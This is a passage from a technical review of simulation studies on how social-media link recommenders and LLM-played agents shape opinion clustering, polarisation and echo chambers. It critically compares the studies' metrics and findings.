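The simplest score is the number of neighbours that a user and a candidate share. It favours popular accounts, which share neighbours with almost everyone. The Jaccard index corrects for this by dividing the overlap by the combined size of the two groups. Cinus and colleagues use a version for one-way links, which compares the accounts that user u follows with the followers of candidate v:

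J(u, v) = (number of accounts in both groups)/(number of accounts in either group)

Suppose a user follows ten accounts. Four of them follow a small account with 8 followers, and six follow a celebrity with 200. The celebrity shares more neighbours with the user, but the small account has the higher Jaccard index, at 4/14 (0.29) compared with 6/204 (0.03).

Both scores are zero for anyone more than two links away. Personalised PageRank can also score more distant accounts, using a random walk that starts at the user, follows a link with probability d and otherwise jumps back to the user. A candidate's score is the share of time the walk spends there. The walk follows one link on average between jumps when d is 0.5, and nearly six when d is 0.85. Raising d therefore makes recommendations less personal and favours accounts that are central to the whole network.

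SALSA, which Twitter used for its "Who to Follow" service, starts with a circle of accounts that score highest on personalised PageRank for a given user. It places all the weight on the user and divides it among the accounts the user follows. Those accounts pass their weight back to everyone in the circle who follows them, and the process repeats, with some weight returning to the user each time, until the scores settle. The algorithm recommends accounts that are popular with people whose follows resemble the user's. The bookshop algorithms that Dandekar and colleagues analysed, SimplePPR and SimpleSALSA, are simpler algorithms related to personalised PageRank and SALSA.

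Cinus and colleagues also include an opinion-based recommender as a benchmark. It uses the formula that Sîrbu and colleagues applied to meetings, so it is more likely to recommend candidates whose opinions are closer to the user's.

Recommendation scores that don't use people's opinions can still correlate with them, since people who follow the same accounts often agree. *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) studied more than 2.5 million friend recommendations that X made to 682 volunteers.

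### Following one simulation through

Cinus and colleagues start with 400 people and about 5,500 one-way links, so each person follows about 14 others. People belong to communities, and each community has a random opinion between 0 and 1. A member adopts the community's opinion with probability η, which the paper calls homophily, and otherwise gets a random opinion. A second parameter, μ, called modularity, sets the share of links that stay inside communities.

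The parameter η describes how much members of a community agree, not how much linked people agree. If η is 0.8 and μ is 0.05, most members of a community share an opinion, but nearly all their links lead outside the community, so neighbours start with largely unrelated opinions.

At each time step, the program visits everyone in random order and gives each person two interactions. Most of these are with an account the person already follows. Occasionally, the recommender suggests a new account instead, and three things happen:

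1. The user accepts or declines, with a probability that depends on the candidate's score. Cinus and colleagues convert scores to percentile ranks, so users accept a candidate who outscores 80% of an initial sample 80% of the time, whichever recommender is running.
2. A user who accepts follows the new account and drops a randomly chosen old one.
3. The user's opinion responds to the new account's opinion.

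The recommender stops about halfway through the run, after roughly 2,200 recommendations, or five or six per person. Opinions then continue to change on a fixed network. Cinus and colleagues chose this number of recommendations because it was the largest that kept the network connected, so their results cannot show a network splitting into disconnected parts.

Every simulation was run with two opinion models. The first is the Deffuant model of bounded confidence, modified so that only the listener changes opinion, with the confidence limit and the step both set to 0.2.

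The second model, which Bala and Goyal proposed in 1998, concerns a question with a right answer. In the paper's example, doctors are deciding whether a new drug works better than an old one. The old drug succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.5%, but the doctors don't know the second figure. An opinion o is a doctor's degree of belief that the new drug is better. Doctors who lean towards the new drug try it on 15 patients, and the doctors who follow them see the results. After seeing k successes, a doctor's belief becomes

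new o = 1/[1 + ((1 − o)/o)·(0.495/0.505)^(2k − 15)]

A doctor at 0.6 who sees 10 successes moves up to 0.62, and one who sees 5 moves down to 0.58. Doctors who lean towards the old drug don't test the new one, so they produce no results on it for others to learn from. A community with unlucky early results can therefore stay wrong as long as it hears only from its own members.

A run of the bounded-confidence model lasts 5,000 steps, and about one interaction in 900 involves a suggestion while the recommender is on. A run of the drug model lasts 100 steps, and the figure is about one in 18. In the bounded-confidence model, opinions have probably formed clusters before most of the new links appear.

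For each combination of η and μ, the results average 500 pairs of runs, with and without the recommender.

### When clustering rises

NCI, the correlation between people's opinions and those of their neighbours, rose under every recommender and both opinion models when η was above 0.5 and μ was below 0.3. In these networks, members of a community mostly agree with each other, but communities still have many links between them. With personalised PageRank, the increase was slightly larger when d was lower, which made the recommendations more personal.

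When η was below 0.5, the recommenders had little effect on NCI or reduced it slightly. When communities were already segregated, the Jaccard recommender mostly made no significant difference, while personalised PageRank and SALSA reduced NCI considerably at some settings. Only the opinion-based recommender tended to increase clustering throughout.

In the network of two triangles joined by one link, a recommender can have the opposite of its usual effect. Everyone is already linked to both other members of their own triangle, so the recommender has no one left to suggest who shares their opinion. For someone without a link to the other triangle, the only stranger with a shared neighbour is the person at the far end of the joining link, who holds the opposite opinion. Cinus and colleagues similarly attribute the reduction under personalised PageRank and SALSA to these algorithms' ability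 to reach distant people and "shuffle together" separate communities.

### Recommenders that rank differently on two measures

Cinus and colleagues also calculated the random walk controversy score (RWC), which measures how well the network separates people with opinions above 0.5 from those below. Personalised PageRank and SALSA increased RWC in most settings, while the Jaccard recommender slightly reduced it. In networks that were already segregated and homophilic, however, the Jaccard recommender increased RWC, SALSA reduced it, and personalised PageRank had little effect.

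The choice of measure therefore affects which recommender looks safest. Personalised PageRank looks safer than Jaccard if a platform has segregated communities and measures only NCI, but Jaccard looks safer if the communities are well connected and the platform measures only RWC.

Cinus and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how far each algorithm searches. Random walks can find candidates throughout a large community, including people several links away, and new links to them pull the whole community further from the others. The Jaccard index can only find people two links away, so it affects the larger structure less.

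The two measures can move in opposite directions in the same runs. With bounded confidence, η at 0.2 and μ at 0.05, personalised PageRank lowered NCI by 0.03 and raised RWC by 0.13. This can happen because RWC doesn't measure differences within each side. If a user with opinion 0.1 swaps an account at 0.1 for one at 0.45, they become less like their neighbours, but the new link doesn't cross the middle.

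Neither measure shows whether opinions moved further apart, and Cinus and colleagues do not report the variance.

### Suggestions and unfollowing

In the main simulations, users drop accounts at random when they accept a suggestion. Cinus and colleagues also tried a version in which the chance of dropping an account is proportional to the difference in opinion. A user is then three times as likely to drop someone whose opinion differs by 0.6 as someone whose opinion differs by 0.2, and never drops someone with the same opinion. The table shows how both measures change under personalised PageRank with bounded confidence, relative to runs without a recommender.

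| η | μ | NCI, random unfollowing | NCI, unfollowing by disagreement | RWC, random unfollowing | RWC, unfollowing by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.03 | +0.64 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | −0.02 | +0.39 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | +0.08 | +0.76 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

Under bounded confidence, with η at 0.8 and μ at 0.05, the recommender increased NCI by 0.08 when users dropped accounts at random and by 0.76 when they tended to drop accounts they disagreed with. In the drug model, the increases were 0.02 and 0.42. Other changes to users' behaviour made little difference. When users were more likely to drop less popular accounts, the increase under bounded confidence was 0.10, and when they varied in how readily they accepted suggestions, it was 0.08 or 0.09.

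No links change in the runs without a recommender, so the 0.76 combines the effects of the suggestions, the selective unfollowing and any interaction between them. Attributing about a tenth of the clustering to the algorithm and the rest to users is therefore more precise than the experiment supports.

Separating these effects would require runs with random suggestions as well. Suppose a user follows five allies and five opponents and replaces four accounts, the same 40% as in the simulation. Random suggestions are allies half the time, while a biased recommender suggests allies 70% of the time. If everyone's opinion stays fixed, the user ends up with the following average number of allies out of ten:

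| | Random suggestions | Biased suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Random unfollowing | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Unfollowing only opponents | 7.0 | 7.8 |

In this example, selective unfollowing adds about two allies and the biased recommender adds fewer than one. Cinus and colleagues ran the equivalents of the two right-hand cells but not the two left-hand ones. Their results make it likely that selective unfollowing matters much more than personalised PageRank in this model, but how much of the effect comes from the recommender is still unknown.

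Users in the model also cannot unfollow anyone until they accept a suggestion, so the recommender sets the rate of unfollowing even when its suggestions are neutral. On a real platform, people can unfollow others without waiting for a suggestion, and accepting one doesn't require them to unfollow anyone.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations in which users were more influenced by opinions similar to their own. When this bias was strong, polarisation rose less with any of the recommenders than on a fixed network without one, because the recommenders brought users into contact with more varied people. Without the bias, some recommenders reduced polarisation and others slightly increased it. *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet, 2021) simulated different recommendation principles on real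 Twitter networks with DeGroot averaging, and likewise found that they could increase or reduce polarisation.

### Three ways to change the suggestions

Cinus and colleagues tested three policies that replace some of personalised PageRank's suggestions:

- The random policy picks any account that the user doesn't follow.
- The diversity policy favours accounts in proportion to their difference in opinion from the user.
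- The popularity policy favours accounts with more followers than average, on the theory that celebrities can connect echo chambers.

The diversity policy reduced clustering the most, especially as measured by NCI. The other two policies performed similarly, with the random policy slightly ahead. Replacing even a small share of suggestions reversed the recommender's effect on both measures. However, the original effect on NCI was small, at most 0.08 in the four settings above with random unfollowing. Cinus and colleagues report no test of the policies with users who drop accounts they disagree with. Such users would tend to drop the new accounts.

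The diversity policy may also change whom users follow without changing their opinions. Under bounded confidence, a user at 0.3 ignores a new account at 0.8, and the new account replaces an old one that might have influenced the user. NCI falls because the user now has a neighbour who disagrees, but the gap between their opinions stays at 0.5.

A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology gives some support to this concern. Mihaila (2026), in *Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks*, generated 350 networks with the method of Cinus and colleagues, removed 30% of the links and replaced them with recommended ones. The score for each candidate was

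λ·(structural similarity) + (1 − λ)·(difference in opinion)

so a lower λ gave more weight to diversity. Mihaila measured the average distance of opinions from the neutral point of 0.5 after ten rounds of influence. Diverse recommendations reduced this distance slightly under DeGroot averaging, where every neighbour has influence. Under bounded confidence, they slightly increased it. All the changes were negligible, between 0.003 and 0.025 under DeGroot averaging, and ten rounds may be too few to show the long-term effect.

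Diverse suggestions also have drawbacks. Mihaila found that they were worse at predicting the links that had been removed, which suggests that users would find them less relevant. Cinus and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unlikely to follow someone with very different views. The 2024 paper *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* reports that, in simulations by Tommasel and Menczer using data on COVID-19 misinformation, algorithms that prioritised diverse connections recommended more accounts that spread misinformation.

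### Friends of friends

Most of the models so far give people some reason to prefer others who agree with them. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) showed that opinions can divide without this preference. Its recommender favours people who share many neighbours with the user, regardless of their opinions.

The process reinforces itself. When a user links to a friend of a friend, the two now share more neighbours with each other's friends, so later suggestions are more likely to come from the same circle. As users replace old links, fewer links lead out of the circle, and its members mostly influence each other. Different circles can then settle on different opinions. Santos and colleagues call the result "inadvertent echo chambers" because no user in the model tries to avoid disagreement.

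They also simulated populations in which some people shift towards the views of opponents they meet and others shift away. Linking people who shared few neighbours still made opinions more moderate, even though contact with opponents could have worsened the division if enough people had shifted away. In an article for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, the same team argues that small changes in how a platform makes recommendations can have large effects on opinions.

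Searching only among friends of friends can also break a network into many pieces. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, compared two versions of Holme and Newman's model, with 100 people and two possible opinions. Under the original "global" rule, a person replacing a link can choose anyone who shares their opinion, while under the "local" rule they must choose a friend of a friend who does. People prefer agreement equally strongly under both rules, so the comparison isolates the effect of the narrower search.

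In 500 runs for each setting, frequent global replacement usually split the network into two camps of similar size. Local replacement produced many smaller groups and left more people with no links at all. The effect was strongest in networks where a person's friends often know each other. In those networks, the most common group size was about 8% of the population.

This is because a friend of a friend always belongs to the same connected part of the network. Once two groups lose their last link, the local rule can never reconnect them, even if they agree, but the global rule can.

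The local rule also left the two opinions more evenly balanced, which means a higher variance. It therefore increased polarisation as well as fragmentation.

### Combining shared neighbours and shared opinions

Real recommenders use both kinds of information. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, combined them in one model. The probability that person i receives person j as a suggestion is

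P(i, j) = ρ·H(i, j) + (1 − ρ)·S(i, j)

where H depends on opinion similarity, S depends on shared neighbours, and ρ sets the balance between them. At ρ = 0, the recommender is the same as that of Santos and colleagues. The two parts are

H(i, j) ∝ [|xᵢ − xⱼ|·(1 − 2ε) + ε]^(−β)
S(i, j) ∝ [nᵢⱼ·(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

Here xᵢ is person i's opinion, nᵢⱼ is the number of neighbours that i and j share, and ε is a little noise that gives even strangers some chance of being recommended. Each part adds up to 1 across everyone person i is not linked to. The exponents β and η set the strength of the two preferences, and this η is unrelated to the η used by Cinus and colleagues. A candidate with four shared neighbours is about 64 times as likely to be recommended as a candidate with one when η is 3, but only about twice as likely when η is 0.5.

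At every step, each person in turn receives one suggestion, accepts it and drops an old link at random. Everyone then updates their opinion at the same time, using a version of Baumann and colleagues' rule in which neighbours who agree reinforce each other.

Dantas Franco and colleagues first gave both exponents the same value. For every ρ, opinions stayed united when the exponents were below a threshold and polarised when they were above it. When opinion similarity had more weight, the threshold was close to 1 and the change was sudden. When shared neighbours had more weight, the threshold was above 1, so opinions stayed united under stronger preferences.

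Above the threshold, the network broke up in different ways:

- With ρ above 0.5, it usually split into two groups of about the same size with opposite opinions.
- With ρ below 0.5, it split into one large group and many small ones that opposed it. The number of pieces was highest when opinions played no part in the recommendations.

The paper measures polarisation as the standard deviation of opinions, which was lower in the second case partly because the sides were unequal in size. The second network may therefore look less polarised, even though it is split into more pieces and its members are just as extreme.

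### Why some links across the divide make opinions milder

Consensus in this model forms at an extreme. With the paper's standard settings, opinions shrink by 1% per step and neighbours can shift them by up to 0.1, so a group that agrees internally ends up close to +10 or −10. When the recommender's preferences are weak, everyone moves to the same extreme. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore also measure radicalisation, the average distance of opinions from 0.

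When the preference for similar opinions was strong, radicalisation was lowest with ρ between 0.5 and 0.75 and a weak preference for shared neighbours (η below about 0.4). The population then formed two camps of similar size that remained linked to each other. With a lower ρ, one side won over the other and the whole population became extreme. With a higher ρ, the camps lost contact and each became more extreme on its own side.

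A simplified version of the model explains the pattern. Suppose two equal camps hold opinions x and −x, the network is fixed, and a share c of each person's links lead to the other camp. Opinions stop changing when

x = 10·(1 − 2c)·tanh(0.3·x)

The camps settle at about ±9.9 if no links cross the divide, at ±7.9 if 10% do, and at ±5.6 if 20% do. Above about 27%, the balance becomes unstable, and a small advantage for one side grows until everybody shares its opinion and moves to the extreme. Opinions are therefore least extreme when the camps have enough contact to moderate each other but not enough for one to absorb the other.

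In these simulations, people can hold milder opinions and still disagree. The standard deviation of opinions is zero when everyone holds the same extreme opinion, and well above zero when two milder camps coexist. A platform that aimed only to reduce polarisation would therefore choose the shared extreme opinion over the two milder camps.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from shared neighbours themselves. When η is low, the structural part of the recommender is close to random. If η is 0.2 and the noise is 0.01, one of the values the researchers tried, a candidate with four shared neighbours is only about three times as likely to be recommended as one with none. Some of the links that hold the camps together may therefore come from nearly random suggestions.

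The benefit has limits. In the supplementary material, Dantas Franco and colleagues found that with β at 4 and ρ above 0.65, radicalisation was lowest only when η was negative, which means recommending people with few shared neighbours. In that range, suggesting random or deliberately distant people would moderate opinions more than suggesting friends of friends.

The simulations used 100 people, and the main patterns also held with 300. A simplified mathematical model gave a similar result for connectivity. Links between the groups remained when the preference for shared neighbours was weak, but disappeared once it became strong enough. This happened at a weaker preference when opinion similarity had more weight.

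### What the opinion rule contributes

Dantas Franco and colleagues chose an opinion rule that leads to consensus on any connected network that is fixed or changes at random, so polarisation in their model can arise only from how the recommender changes the links. This makes cause and effect clear, but the model cannot be used to estimate how much a recommender would add to a division with other causes, such as fixed inner opinions or limited tolerance.

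How quickly links change relative to opinions also matters. Everyone in this model replaces a link each time opinions update, so the network can reorganise while opinions have barely moved. Users in Cinus and colleagues' bounded-confidence runs have about 900 interactions for every suggestion, so opinions can settle before the recommender has changed the network much. Neither paper matches these speeds to data from a platform.

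The argument for keeping camps connected also assumes that people keep listening to opponents. Dantas Franco and colleagues suggest a further test with bounded confidence, in which people ignore opinions that differ from their own by more than a set limit. Links between camps further apart than that limit would have no moderating effect.

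## Simulations with language-model agents

The simulations described so far use a formula to update people's opinions. In the newer type, a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, simulates every user. It reads what other users wrote, then writes posts, states opinions or chooses whom to follow.

### How a model plays a user

In *Decoding Echo Chambers*, Wang and colleagues simulate 50 agents, all played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agents differ in the text that the model receives. Each agent's persona states its gender, age (18 to 64), education and personality. For each of five standard personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness, the agent has an even chance of getting the positive or negative version. Agents have numbers instead of names so that the model cannot draw conclusions from a name.

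Each simulated day has three steps:

1. The agent reads the opinions of some of its neighbours on a topic such as euthanasia.
2. The model summarises the day's conversations in a short-term memory and adds the gist to a long-term memory, because the full record would soon become too long.
3. The model reflects on the persona, the memories and the agent's previous opinion. It then writes a new opinion and reports a belief from −2 (strong opposition) to 2 (strong support).

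The agents influence each other through the text, and the researchers measure the result with the reported number. The text also includes the agents' reasons, which a formula cannot provide. One impulsive agent moderately rejected euthanasia by day 3, citing "potential abuse", and strongly rejected it by day 8, recalling a contact who had stressed the "inherent value of life". However, a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any change of mind, so its explanation is weak evidence that people would change their minds for the same reason.

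Wang and colleagues checked whether the personas had any effect. Agents whose traits should make them easier to influence changed their beliefs by 1.09 points on average, and the others by 0.83. But the changes varied widely within each group (a variance of about 0.8). If the groups were similar in size, the gap of 0.26 is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Fifty agents on three networks

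The simulation ran for 30 days on three types of network. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have far more links than the other agents. A small-world network has tightly knit neighbourhoods but short paths between them, and a random network has neither hubs nor tightly knit neighbourhoods. Links never change, so the recommender only selects what agents read, by showing each agent only those neighbours whose beliefs are within 2 points of its own.

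This filter is mild, since an agent at 0 sees all its neighbours and an agent at +2 misses only those below 0. In the rule-based simulations of Sîrbu and colleagues, where any two agents could meet, a limit this wide (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) always led to consensus.

Wang and colleagues ran the Friedkin-Johnsen and bounded-confidence models for comparison. The table shows the changes between the start and end of the runs.

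| Network | Agents | Variance | Global disagreement | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Friedkin-Johnsen | −0.240 | −0.285 | +0.576 |
| Small-world | Bounded confidence | −0.219 | −0.254 | +0.418 |
| Small-world | Language model | +0.584 | −0.185 | +0.400 |
| Scale-free | Friedkin-Johnsen | −0.227 | −0.258 | +0.447 |
| Scale-free | Bounded confidence | +0.238 | +0.147 | +0.194 |
| Scale-free | Language model | +0.584 | −0.471 | +0.670 |
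| Random | Friedkin-Johnsen | −0.221 | −0.177 | +0.209 |
| Random | Bounded confidence | +0.002 | −0.003 | +0.029 |
| Random | Language model | +0.936 | +0.164 | +0.486 |

On the scale-free network, the language-model agents' opinions moved further apart overall, while neighbours' opinions became more alike. In the Friedkin-Johnsen runs, neighbours' opinions also became more alike, but opinions across the whole population moved closer together. NCI rose in both cases because agents influenced by their neighbours come to resemble them, whether or not a recommender filters the opinions they see.

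The runs show that GPT-4o-mini agents behave differently from averaging rules. Wang and colleagues treat the rise in variance as a sign of realism and say that the numerical models fail to capture polarisation, but they do not compare either kind of model with real people's opinions over time, so the runs do not establish that the agents behave more like people.

They also conclude that random networks resist echo chambers, because global disagreement rose on the random network. But global disagreement tends to rise whenever opinions spread out, and variance increased most on that network. Disagreement rose by 0.164 there while variance rose by 0.936, so neighbours became more alike relative to the population as a whole. NCI also rose more on the random network than on the small-world one, which supports this interpretation.

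### Two nudges

Wang and colleagues tested two nudges to reduce polarisation on the scale-free network. The active nudge showed agents with a polarised stance an opposing view from another user. The passive nudge showed agents with extreme views a general reminder, such as "Issues are rarely black and white", without arguing for either side. With either nudge, fewer agents ended at the extremes, and both variance and NCI were lower than with no nudge.

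Language-model agents are well suited to simulating the passive nudge, which a numerical model has no obvious way to represent, but their responses to it are also the hardest to trust. Developers train chat models to follow instructions and to present several sides of a controversy. A model may therefore follow a sentence recommending open-mindedness as an instruction, while a person scrolling through a feed might ignore it.

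### Reproducing the result

In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations*, Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this simulation from parts that they could replace one at a time. EASE stands for environments, agents, simulation engines and evaluation metrics. They kept GPT-4o-mini as the language model and averaged the results of five runs with different random seeds.

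On the scale-free network, variance rose by 0.590, global disagreement fell by 0.362 and NCI rose by 0.579, close to the original results. The other two networks matched the original results less closely. Variance, global disagreement and NCI rose by 0.520, 0.023 and 0.296 on the small-world network, and by 0.460, 0.048 and 0.353 on the random network. Sarangi and colleagues also reran the original code, which reproduced the general trends but not the published numbers.

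The original study claimed that small-world networks foster echo chambers while random networks resist them, based on global disagreement falling in one and rising in the other. In the reproduction, global disagreement barely changed in either network, so the claim has little support. The result for the scale-free network is better supported.

### Showing agents their opponents

Sarangi and colleagues then changed which neighbours the agents on the scale-free network could see. The table gives the final values, and subtracting the reported changes from them gives the starting values.

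| Neighbours shown | Variance | Global disagreement | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the run | 2.132 | 2.590 | −0.197 |
| Similar | 2.722 | 2.228 | 0.382 |
| Random | 2.431 | not given | 0.447 |
| Opposing | 1.796 | 1.557 | 0.412 |

The original comparison lacked a null model, which random exposure provides. Under random exposure, variance still rose by 0.30, about half the increase under similar exposure. Roughly half of the polarisation therefore came from how the agents respond to each other on this network, and the rest came from the recommender's preference for similar views. Showing agents their opponents reduced the variance below its starting value.

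NCI did not fall with it. The change from 0.382 to 0.412 is small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of about 0.1 in a related set), so it is safer to say that NCI stayed the same than that it rose. The two measures can change differently because NCI ignores the size of opinion differences. If every agent moved 19% of the way towards the population's mean, variance would fall by 34%, as it did here, and NCI would not change. Global disagreement would also fall by 34%; it actually fell by 30%.

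The opposing feed seems to have made the agents more moderate without changing who resembled whom. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that agents may have moved together as local groups or formed new local agreement. Either is possible, because an agent becomes more like an opposing neighbour by moving towards it. Anyone judging the opposing feed by NCI alone would conclude that it had failed, although the population had become much less divided.

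### Changing the parts of an agent

In another version, agents could post, repost, reply and like on a simulated Twitter, and they reported their beliefs in a separate survey. The pattern persisted, with a final variance of 2.990 and an NCI of 0.411. Sarangi and colleagues then altered the agents.

The original prompts remind agents of their own previous opinion. Without the reminder, variance ended at 2.695 and NCI at 0.295, and agents' beliefs changed more than twice as much from step to step. With the reminder kept but the two-part memory replaced by a simpler one, variance ended at 2.641 and NCI at 0.193. With both changes, variance ended at 2.391 and NCI at 0.120, and variance rose by only 0.26 over the run, compared with 0.86 in the original setup. Much of the polarisation therefore depended on the design of the agents' memory and prompts.

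The choice of model mattered even more for local similarity. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, did not produce an echo chamber, although the other model did with the same network, feed and personas. Variance still rose with Qwen3.5-4B, to 2.605, but NCI ended at −0.110 and neighbours disagreed more than at the start.

### Several topics at once

People usually discuss more than one issue, and their views on one can affect their views on another. Zuo and colleagues gave 50 agents beliefs on several topics and placed them on a scale-free network for 30 rounds. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, an older model. In each round, a recommender proposed a topic to each agent, based on the topic's popularity and how often the agent had already discussed it.

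The simulations compared two rules for neighbour selection. One averages each agent's beliefs across all topics and allows contact only between neighbours whose averages differ by at most 0.1. This rule can match agents who disagree on every topic. For example, an agent with beliefs of +2 and −2 on two topics can talk to one with −2 and +2, because both average zero. But an agent with +1 and +1 cannot talk to one with +1 and +0.5, even though their beliefs are similar, because their averages differ by 0.25. Under the other rule, the language model reads both agents' personas and beliefs and answers yes or no to whether they can talk.

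Beliefs also fade towards neutrality according to the formula

v(t+1) = v(t)·e^(−0.01·|v(t)|)

so a belief of 2 would shrink to about 1.25 over 30 rounds if nothing else affected it.

Zuo and colleagues report that neighbouring agents became more alike when they discussed a single topic than when they also discussed unrelated ones. Adding a topic closely aligned with the main one strengthened the convergence, and adding an opposed topic weakened it. They describe these effects as amplifying or reducing echo chambers. The differences may partly reflect the number of conversations, because agents who divide 30 rounds among several topics have fewer exchanges about each. Measuring time by the number of conversations about the main topic, instead of by rounds, would show whether the other topics have any further effect.

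The results also include versions without some of the mechanisms. The table shows changes from start to finish.

| Version | Variance | Global disagreement | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single topic, Wang and colleagues' framework | −1.570 | −1.908 | +0.604 |
| Full model, average-belief rule | −1.186 | −1.578 | +0.479 |
| Full model, language model chooses neighbours | −1.132 | −1.330 | +0.493 |
| Without fading beliefs | −1.492 | −1.721 | +0.556 |
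| Without topic selection | −1.994 | −2.175 | +0.163 |
| Without any of the mechanisms | −2.155 | −2.419 | +0.132 |

In the full model, NCI rose by 0.479, more than three times as much as in the stripped-down version. Judged by NCI alone, the mechanisms increased the local similarity they were meant to prevent. Zuo and colleagues, however, write that the full model keeps the rise in NCI relatively low and so suppresses local homogeneity.

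Near-consensus in the stripped version would resolve the contradiction, and we can use the variance to test whether it occurred. Variance cannot be negative, so it must have started at 2.155 or more in the stripped version. If the initial beliefs were random whole numbers from −2 to 2, the expected variance is about 2, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.24 for 50 agents. The variance is therefore unlikely to have started far above 2.155, and it probably ended close to zero. From the same start, the variance in the full model would have ended at about 1, with considerable disagreement left.

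Near consensus, NCI can be low even though almost all neighbours agree. In a ring of 50 people where 49 hold +1 and one holds 0, ECI is 0.99 and on average 96% of a person's neighbours share that person's opinion, but NCI is −0.03. NCI is low because the one dissenter's neighbours all hold +1, and most other people have identical opinions, which contribute little to the correlation.

Zuo and colleagues' charts fit this explanation. They also use the name NCI, but for the share of neighbours whose opinions are within 0.1 of an agent's, and on that measure the full model has less local similarity than the stripped one. Both results can be true if the stripped population nearly agreed. This is the most likely reading, though confirming it would require the starting and final variances. If so, the mechanisms slowed the whole population's convergence rather than breaking up echo chambers. The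 findings on related topics need the same caution, because they rely on ECI, which also rises as a population approaches consensus.

The first row of the table raises a further problem, because the original study and a later run of the same framework had opposite results on whether the population divides. In the original study, language-model agents on a scale-free network became more polarised, with variance rising by 0.584. When Zuo and colleagues ran the framework with Qwen2.5-7B, variance fell by 1.570. Differences in topics or settings may have contributed, and Zuo and colleagues list only one random seed, so some of the differences between rows could also be chance.

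### Agents that choose their own links

In *Large Language Model Driven Agents for Simulating Echo Chamber Formation*, Gu, Luo and colleagues (2025) let agents change both their links and their opinions. At each step, a random user sees a few posts from friends or recommended accounts, and the language model writes a new post in that user's style. The model then rates how compatible the user is with others, based on their recent posts. Users tend to unfollow incompatible accounts and follow compatible ones.

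In a simulation about COVID-19 vaccines with artificial starting opinions, ChatGPT agents split into opposing camps, while agents using Google's Gemini mostly converged on a positive view. Gu and colleagues suspect that the companies' training made the models respond differently to the topic of vaccines. They therefore compared simulations using six language models, and the equation-based model of Sasahara and colleagues, with real Twitter data on vaccines and the war in Ukraine. Each simulation started from 6,000 tweet records and ran for 2,000 steps, and they averaged the results over five runs.

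The real vaccine network had a modularity of 0.713. Simulations with Gemma, an open Google model, produced slightly more separation (0.730), and those with ChatGPT produced less (0.686). The real Ukraine network was much less divided, at 0.371, because most users belonged to one large pro-Ukrainian community. Simulations with Gemini gave 0.384, and the equations gave 0.414.

The equations did better than most of the language models on the clustering coefficient, which measures how often a user's contacts are linked to each other, although Gu and colleagues conclude that the equations consistently did worse. They came closer to the real value than all six language models on the Ukraine data and four of the six on the vaccine data. Each simulation also began with a network built from real tweets, so some of the resemblance to the real network may have remained from the start. A run in which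 users never changed their links would show how much of it did.

The generated tweets were less varied than real ones. When Gu and colleagues grouped tweets by meaning, the average distance within a group was 0.53 for simulated tweets and 0.75 for real ones. If all users write similarly, agents may recognise and follow their allies more easily than people do.

### Division without a ranking algorithm

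Larooij and Törnberg (2025) ask in *Can We Fix Social Media?* whether a platform can avoid segregation by changing its feed. They created 500 agents from the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters, so that the agents had realistic combinations of age, income, religion and party. GPT-4o-mini controlled the agents for 10,000 steps, in which they posted about news headlines, reposted and followed each other.

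The network separated by party. The E–I index is the number of links between parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so only about 8% of links crossed party lines. Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

Half of each ten-post feed consisted of much-reposted posts from accounts the agent did not follow, so Larooij and Törnberg's statement that these patterns arose without recommendation algorithms is not quite accurate. A version that chose those posts by recency provides better evidence. Party segregation did not fall in that version, so ranking by popularity was not the main cause of segregation in this model.

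They tested six remedies in stronger forms than a commercial platform would be likely to use:

- Showing strangers' posts in chronological order greatly reduced inequality in followers and reposts, but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence.
- Giving less prominence to much-reposted content reduced inequality by a smaller amount.
- Promoting posts from the other party had little effect, because agents still engaged mainly with their own side.
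- Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning moved the E–I index to −0.74 and weakened the advantage of partisan users, but concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Hiding follower and repost counts led agents to follow and repost more, with little effect on segregation.
- Hiding biographies when agents decided whom to follow also left segregation largely unchanged.

Even with the largest improvement, only about 13% of links crossed party lines. One of the five ordinary runs also reached −0.74, so part of that improvement may be due to chance.

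The study measures segregation, not opinion polarisation, because agents keep the party they start with. Its results are consistent with the rule-based simulations in which users' own choices sorted the network more than the recommender did. But the choices here are GPT-4o-mini's predictions of whom a Republican or Democrat would follow. If the model exaggerates partisan loyalty, the simulation will overstate segregation and understate the effects of the remedies. Larooij and Törnberg treat those effects as upper limits on what a platform could achieve, but this holds only if agents respond to posts as people do. Llama and DeepSeek models produced similar patterns in runs without the remedies, so the patterns are less likely to be a quirk of one model, but all the models may have learned the same stereotype.

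### Too few agents, and too much agreement

Fifty agents are few for a study of network structure. A scale-free network of that size has only a handful of hubs, so the initial opinions of two or three agents can affect the outcome. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations with 64 to 4,096 agents, varying the model, the network and other settings. Some effects appeared only in large populations. For example, agents who could see their own earlier survey answers were more likely to switch to the majority view, but only with 1,024 agents or more.

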